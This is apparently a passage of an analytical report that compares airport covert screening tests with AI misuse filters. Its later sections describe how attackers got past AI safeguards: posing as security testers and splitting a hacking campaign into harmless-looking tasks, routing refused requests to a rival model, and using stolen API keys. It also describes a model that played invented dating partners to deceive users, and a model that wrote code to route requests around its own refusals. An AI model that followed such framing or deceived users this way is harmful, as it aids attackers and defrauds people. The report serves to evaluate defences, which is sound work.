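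The shoe-screening case showed that a legal deadline doesn't guarantee a reply. But when the TSA missed its 90-day deadline, the Inspector General could cite the missed date and ask for documents. AISI had no comparable deadline to enforce when it could not verify the repairs to GPT-5.5.

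## What real attackers did, and whether the tests had covered it

Fixing what testers find protects people only if real attackers would have used the same weakness. Attackers have got past tested defences in three main ways. Some used an unfamiliar version of a known attack, such as a bomb hidden in a new place. Others did something the rules allowed. Others took a route that avoided the defence. Testers can prepare screeners for unfamiliar versions by varying their test objects. But a screener who follows the rules will hand back a permitted item, and a filter can't block a request that someone sends to another company's model.

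### Four plots against US flights

| Plot | What checkpoints mainly looked for | What the attackers did | How it ended | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings, September 2001 | Guns, large knives and bombs | Probably carried short knives that the rules allowed | All 19 hijackers boarded, and nearly 3,000 people died | Knife ban and stronger cockpit doors |
| Shoe bomb, December 2001 | Metal weapons, and bombs in bags | Richard Reid hid explosive in his shoes | Crew and passengers overpowered him | Shoe checks for some passengers, then for all from August 2006 |
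| Liquids plot, August 2006 | Metal weapons and solid explosives | Plotters planned to carry liquid explosive in drink bottles | British police arrested them first | Ban on most liquids, soon relaxed to allow small containers |
| Underwear bomb, December 2009 | Metal on the body, and bombs in bags | Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab wore a bomb without metal parts | The bomb failed to explode | Body scanners became a main check |

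The September 2001 hijackers took advantage of the rules on knives. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, the FAA's guidelines banned knives only if the blade was at least four inches long or local law forbade them. The airlines' guide banned box cutters but allowed "pocket utility knives", and did not explain how to tell them apart. The commission's staff thought several hijackers had probably carried permitted knives.

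Three of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 set off a metal detector at Washington Dulles airport, and screeners checked two of them with a hand-held detector before letting them through. The guidelines required screeners to give back any short knife they found.

Airlines had also picked out nine of the 19 hijackers for extra security, mostly with a computer program. The extra security covered only their checked luggage, because the FAA worried most about a bomber who would put a bomb on a plane without boarding it. The Congressional Research Service (2004) listed this focus on bombers among the weaknesses the hijackers exploited, along with the policy of cooperating with hijackers.

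The FAA's tests with standard objects measured whether screeners found forbidden items, so even a perfect score would not have kept a permitted knife off a plane. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA's exception for knives puzzling to some*, the four-inch limit on knives dated from 1972, and the many outside reports criticizing aviation security had not treated knives as a major concern.

The commission's staff believed that the hijackers had practised on earlier flights and had a plan that would work however good the screeners were. Published audits had shown that screeners missed many weapons, but the hijackers apparently did not rely on this weakness.

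After the attacks, the government banned small knives as well as large ones. By December 2005, the TSA thought the list of banned items was too long. It told the U.S. Senate that stronger cockpit doors had made some items much less dangerous, and that searching for them took time away from searching for more dangerous ones. GAO reported that the TSA then allowed some tools and scissors with blades of up to four inches. Security Magazine's *TSA Will Permit Knives on U.S. Planes* (2013) reported that the TSA also planned to allow small pocketknives that year, but GAO later recorded that the agency had not carried out the plan.

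The other three plots used unfamiliar versions of a known attack. Security officials were already worried about bombs before Lockerbie, and the plotters arrested in Manila in 1995 had already worked with liquid explosives. But a metal detector can't detect an explosive with no metal in it, and screeners couldn't reliably tell a bottle of explosive from a soft drink on an ordinary X-ray image.

The TSA keeps its test scenarios secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it had run covert tests with bombs like these. Such tests might not have mattered, because none of the three plots went through a US checkpoint. Reid flew from Paris, Abdulmutallab boarded in Amsterdam, and the liquids plotters planned to leave from London. They may have chosen those airports because they were already nearby, rather than to avoid American screening. Either way, the three plots are weak evidence about how well American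 screeners or their testers did their jobs.

The US government nevertheless changed its own checkpoints after each plot. In April 2009 the TSA was still trying out body scanners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2009). When Abdulmutallab attacked that December, the TSA had 40 scanners at 19 airports and used none as the main check (Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*). It then raised its planned total from 878 to 1,800. Two months before the attack, GAO had pointed out that the TSA had not studied how a terrorist might evade the scanners, and in March 2010 GAO said it was still unclear whether they would have detected the underwear bomb. The Inspector General's auditors got past this kind of machine in 2015.

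*Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the underwear bomb, lists 14 points of failure. All of them concern visas, watchlists and the handling of intelligence rather than airport screening. A covert tester with a clean record and a dummy bomb would not have exposed any of them.

### Hackers who posed as security testers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

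Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The hackers told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which is a common and legal job. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

This attack combined a familiar lie with conduct that the rules permit. Claude may help an honest security tester, but the same task can also be part of a real break-in. The four-inch rule was easier for airport screeners to apply, because a knife's length doesn't depend on who is carrying it.

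Public tests had covered the attackers' lie better than their campaign. Many known jailbreaks involve role-play, and Young's prompts put harmful requests in a business or research setting, where guard models did badly. But Anthropic's public bounties up to then had covered weapons, not hacking. Most published prompt sets are also scored one request at a time. AgentHarm includes multi-step tasks, but they are much shorter than a campaign that runs for days across many sessions.

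The length of the campaign eventually exposed the hackers. Suppose a filter flags one in 1,000 of the harmless-looking tasks in such a campaign. Over 5,000 tasks, the chance of at least one flag is about 99%. But an honest security tester who sent as many tasks would be just as likely to be flagged. To tell the two apart, the company has to look at what the whole account is doing and to whom. A test that scores single requests can't measure how well the company does this.

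Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Getting past the filter did not guarantee useful help. The AI often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results.

### Harmful work that the filter allowed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes cases in which nobody needed a jailbreak. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. One asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its biological classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so the classifier hardly interfered with this work, as the company had intended.

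Anthropic did not accuse the researchers of meaning harm, and their work may have made the company uncomfortable without being dangerous. It had banned both accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer service. But the cases show how a filter can miss very few forbidden requests and still allow dangerous help. A tester who scores the filter against its own policy will count any answer the policy allows as correct. Only someone who questions the policy, as the TSA's Inspection office could question screening procedures, would report that answer as a weakness.

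A stricter filter would block much medical research. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Limiting access in this way resembles strengthening the cockpit door, which reduced the danger from small blades without requiring screeners to find every one.

In another case, a company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played people looking for a partner. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked to at least 25,000 users, who thought they were human. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. The filter therefore lacked the information it needed, and a larger set of forbidden prompts would not have supplied it. In a few conversations, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model stayed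 in character anyway. That was a failure of judgement that a test could have caught.

### Routes around the filter

Even a filter that works perfectly may not stop an attacker from getting help elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served virologists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

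Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer later wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code after being told the code was meant to avoid needless refusals.

In a second case, a researcher studying bird flu used only Claude's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. If that is right, the classifiers were useful even though the researcher found a way around them. Their value depended on how much worse the researcher's other options were, which a test of the classifiers alone can't show. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to showing this because it compares the cost of breaking different companies' models.

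Stolen access avoids a different part of the defence. Criminals steal the keys that let a business's software use an AI model, then use or resell them. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The classifiers still screened each request, but the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, so identity checks and bans targeted the wrong customers.

Government evidence also points to these routes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC linked the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The developer of a closed model could improve its filter without affecting attacks that use open models.

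Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September account involved its strongest classes of model, and in that case a rival copied a model's abilities. The newer filters may have kept criminals away, but Anthropic also had little time to find, investigate and publish misuse of Claude Fable 5. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, and that model was on sale without interruption only from July.

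### Why so few attacks on flights succeeded

The strongest evidence against relying on covert tests is that screeners missed most of the test items in 2015, yet no attacker had destroyed a US airliner since 2001. If the checkpoint was so easy to get through, there should apparently have been more disasters. A rough formula for the number of successful attacks in a year is

*N* × *m* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of people who try, *m* is the chance that the checkpoint misses their weapon, and *q* is the chance that the rest of the plan works. A covert test estimates *m*. A quiet decade suggests only that the whole product is small, so a high miss rate and a low number of attacks are compatible.

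*N* may be small partly because screening deters attackers. A checkpoint that misses most weapons can still deter a group that needs every member to get through. The September 2001 plan depended on getting several teams aboard, and the 9/11 Commission's staff thought the plan might have collapsed if several men had failed to board. Suppose a plot requires 19 people to carry forbidden items, and screeners detect each item independently. If they detect 4%, as in the 2015 tests, all 19 people get through 46% of the time. If they detect 20%, about the reported rate in 2017, that chance falls to 1.4%. A lone bomber's chance of getting through falls only from 96% to 80%.

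Deterrence is hard to demonstrate because people who give up leave few records. The 2001 hijackers' apparent choice of permitted knives suggests that they took screening seriously, but it also shows that determined attackers can change their method. Screening may also have helped by pushing bombers towards small devices without metal, which were harder to set off. Reid and Abdulmutallab both failed to detonate theirs. Covert tests don't measure this benefit, since a dummy bomb that gets through counts as a miss whether or not a real one like it would work.

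Other layers lower *q*. Police stopped the liquids plot before anyone reached a checkpoint, and passengers and crew stopped Reid. But a long list of layers can overstate the protection. In 2001 US aviation had seven, including intelligence, baggage checks and security on board. Two were irrelevant to the hijackers' plan, and the commission's staff concluded that they really had to beat only the checkpoint.

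Luck also prevented some disasters. After the underwear bomb failed, Senator Kit Bond warned that the country could not depend on "dumb luck, incompetent terrorists and alert citizens", according to Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010).

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart put more weight on the scarcity of capable terrorists. In a 2011 cost-benefit analysis of body scanners, they asked how often terrorists would have to attack to justify the machines. If *C* is the yearly cost, *L* the loss from a successful attack and *R* the share of the risk that the scanners remove, the break-even number of attacks per year is

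*C* / (*L* × *R*).

They estimated that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year and reduced the risk of an attack by 5% to 10%, and that an attack would cause a loss of $2 billion to $50 billion. At the middle of each range, the scanners would break even if there were otherwise about 0.6 attacks a year from US airports, or more than one every two years. They doubted that the scanners were worth the money because attacks were much rarer than that.

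The result is sensitive to the assumed loss, and an attack on the scale of September 2001 would cost more than Mueller and Stewart's upper figure. In estimating *R*, they also tried to account for attacks that other layers would have stopped anyway. The 2015 tests suggest that their estimate may have been too high for the scanners as the TSA then used them. Their argument is a good reason to ask whether screening is worth its price, but it doesn't contradict the covert tests, because a scarcity of attackers reduces the damage a bad checkpoint does without making the checkpoint any better at detection.

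By September 2001 there had been no hijacking or bombing of a US airliner for more than a decade. Many people in aviation security took this to mean that screening worked, though the covert tests suggested otherwise. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, ten years without an attack is evidence only that attacks happen less often than about once every three years. Even that assumes the future will resemble the past, and a new group with a new plan can change *N* and *q* at once.

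### Whether AI misuse will stay rare too

Deterrence is weaker for AI misuse than at airport checkpoints. A terrorist caught at a checkpoint usually doesn't get another try, but the operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of losing its accounts. A hacker working for a foreign government also has little reason to fear arrest. Anthropic can still make attackers spend time and money on new accounts, but that deters a well-funded group less than a hobbyist.

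Attackers aren't scarce either, at least in hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample covers one company and includes only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the rise. The rating measures how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

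They also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Squaring that figure suggests skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. This matters for Mueller and Stewart's argument because a shortage of competent attackers protects people less if AI can supply the competence. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

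The scarcity of capable attackers probably offers more protection against biological weapons, since few people want to cause a mass killing and those who do still need materials and laboratory skill. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That is mildly reassuring about intentions, but the search would have missed anyone using another company's model.

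The airport lesson that applies best to AI is that other layers of security can stop attacks that the filter misses. According to the NCSC, ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which used no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to be easy to detect. Most of the roughly 30 targets in the 2025 campaign apparently had no confirmed break-in, though Anthropic's bans may have stopped some attacks early. The filter matters more in dating-app scams, because a person deceived by an invented partner has no security department to protect them.

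All these judgements rest mainly on detected cases. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and it chose its September examples because they were notable and new, so they can't show which route attackers use most. A criminal who runs an open model at home leaves no record with any AI company. If a developer detects a tenth of misuse one year and a fifth the next, its count will double even if misuse stays the same.

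Counts of air attacks are much more complete than counts of AI-assisted attacks, because a destroyed airliner is impossible to miss. A hacker can steal files without the victim noticing, and a victim who does notice may never learn that the hacker used AI. A low number of known AI-assisted attacks would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the low number of air attacks in the 1990s was for airport screening.
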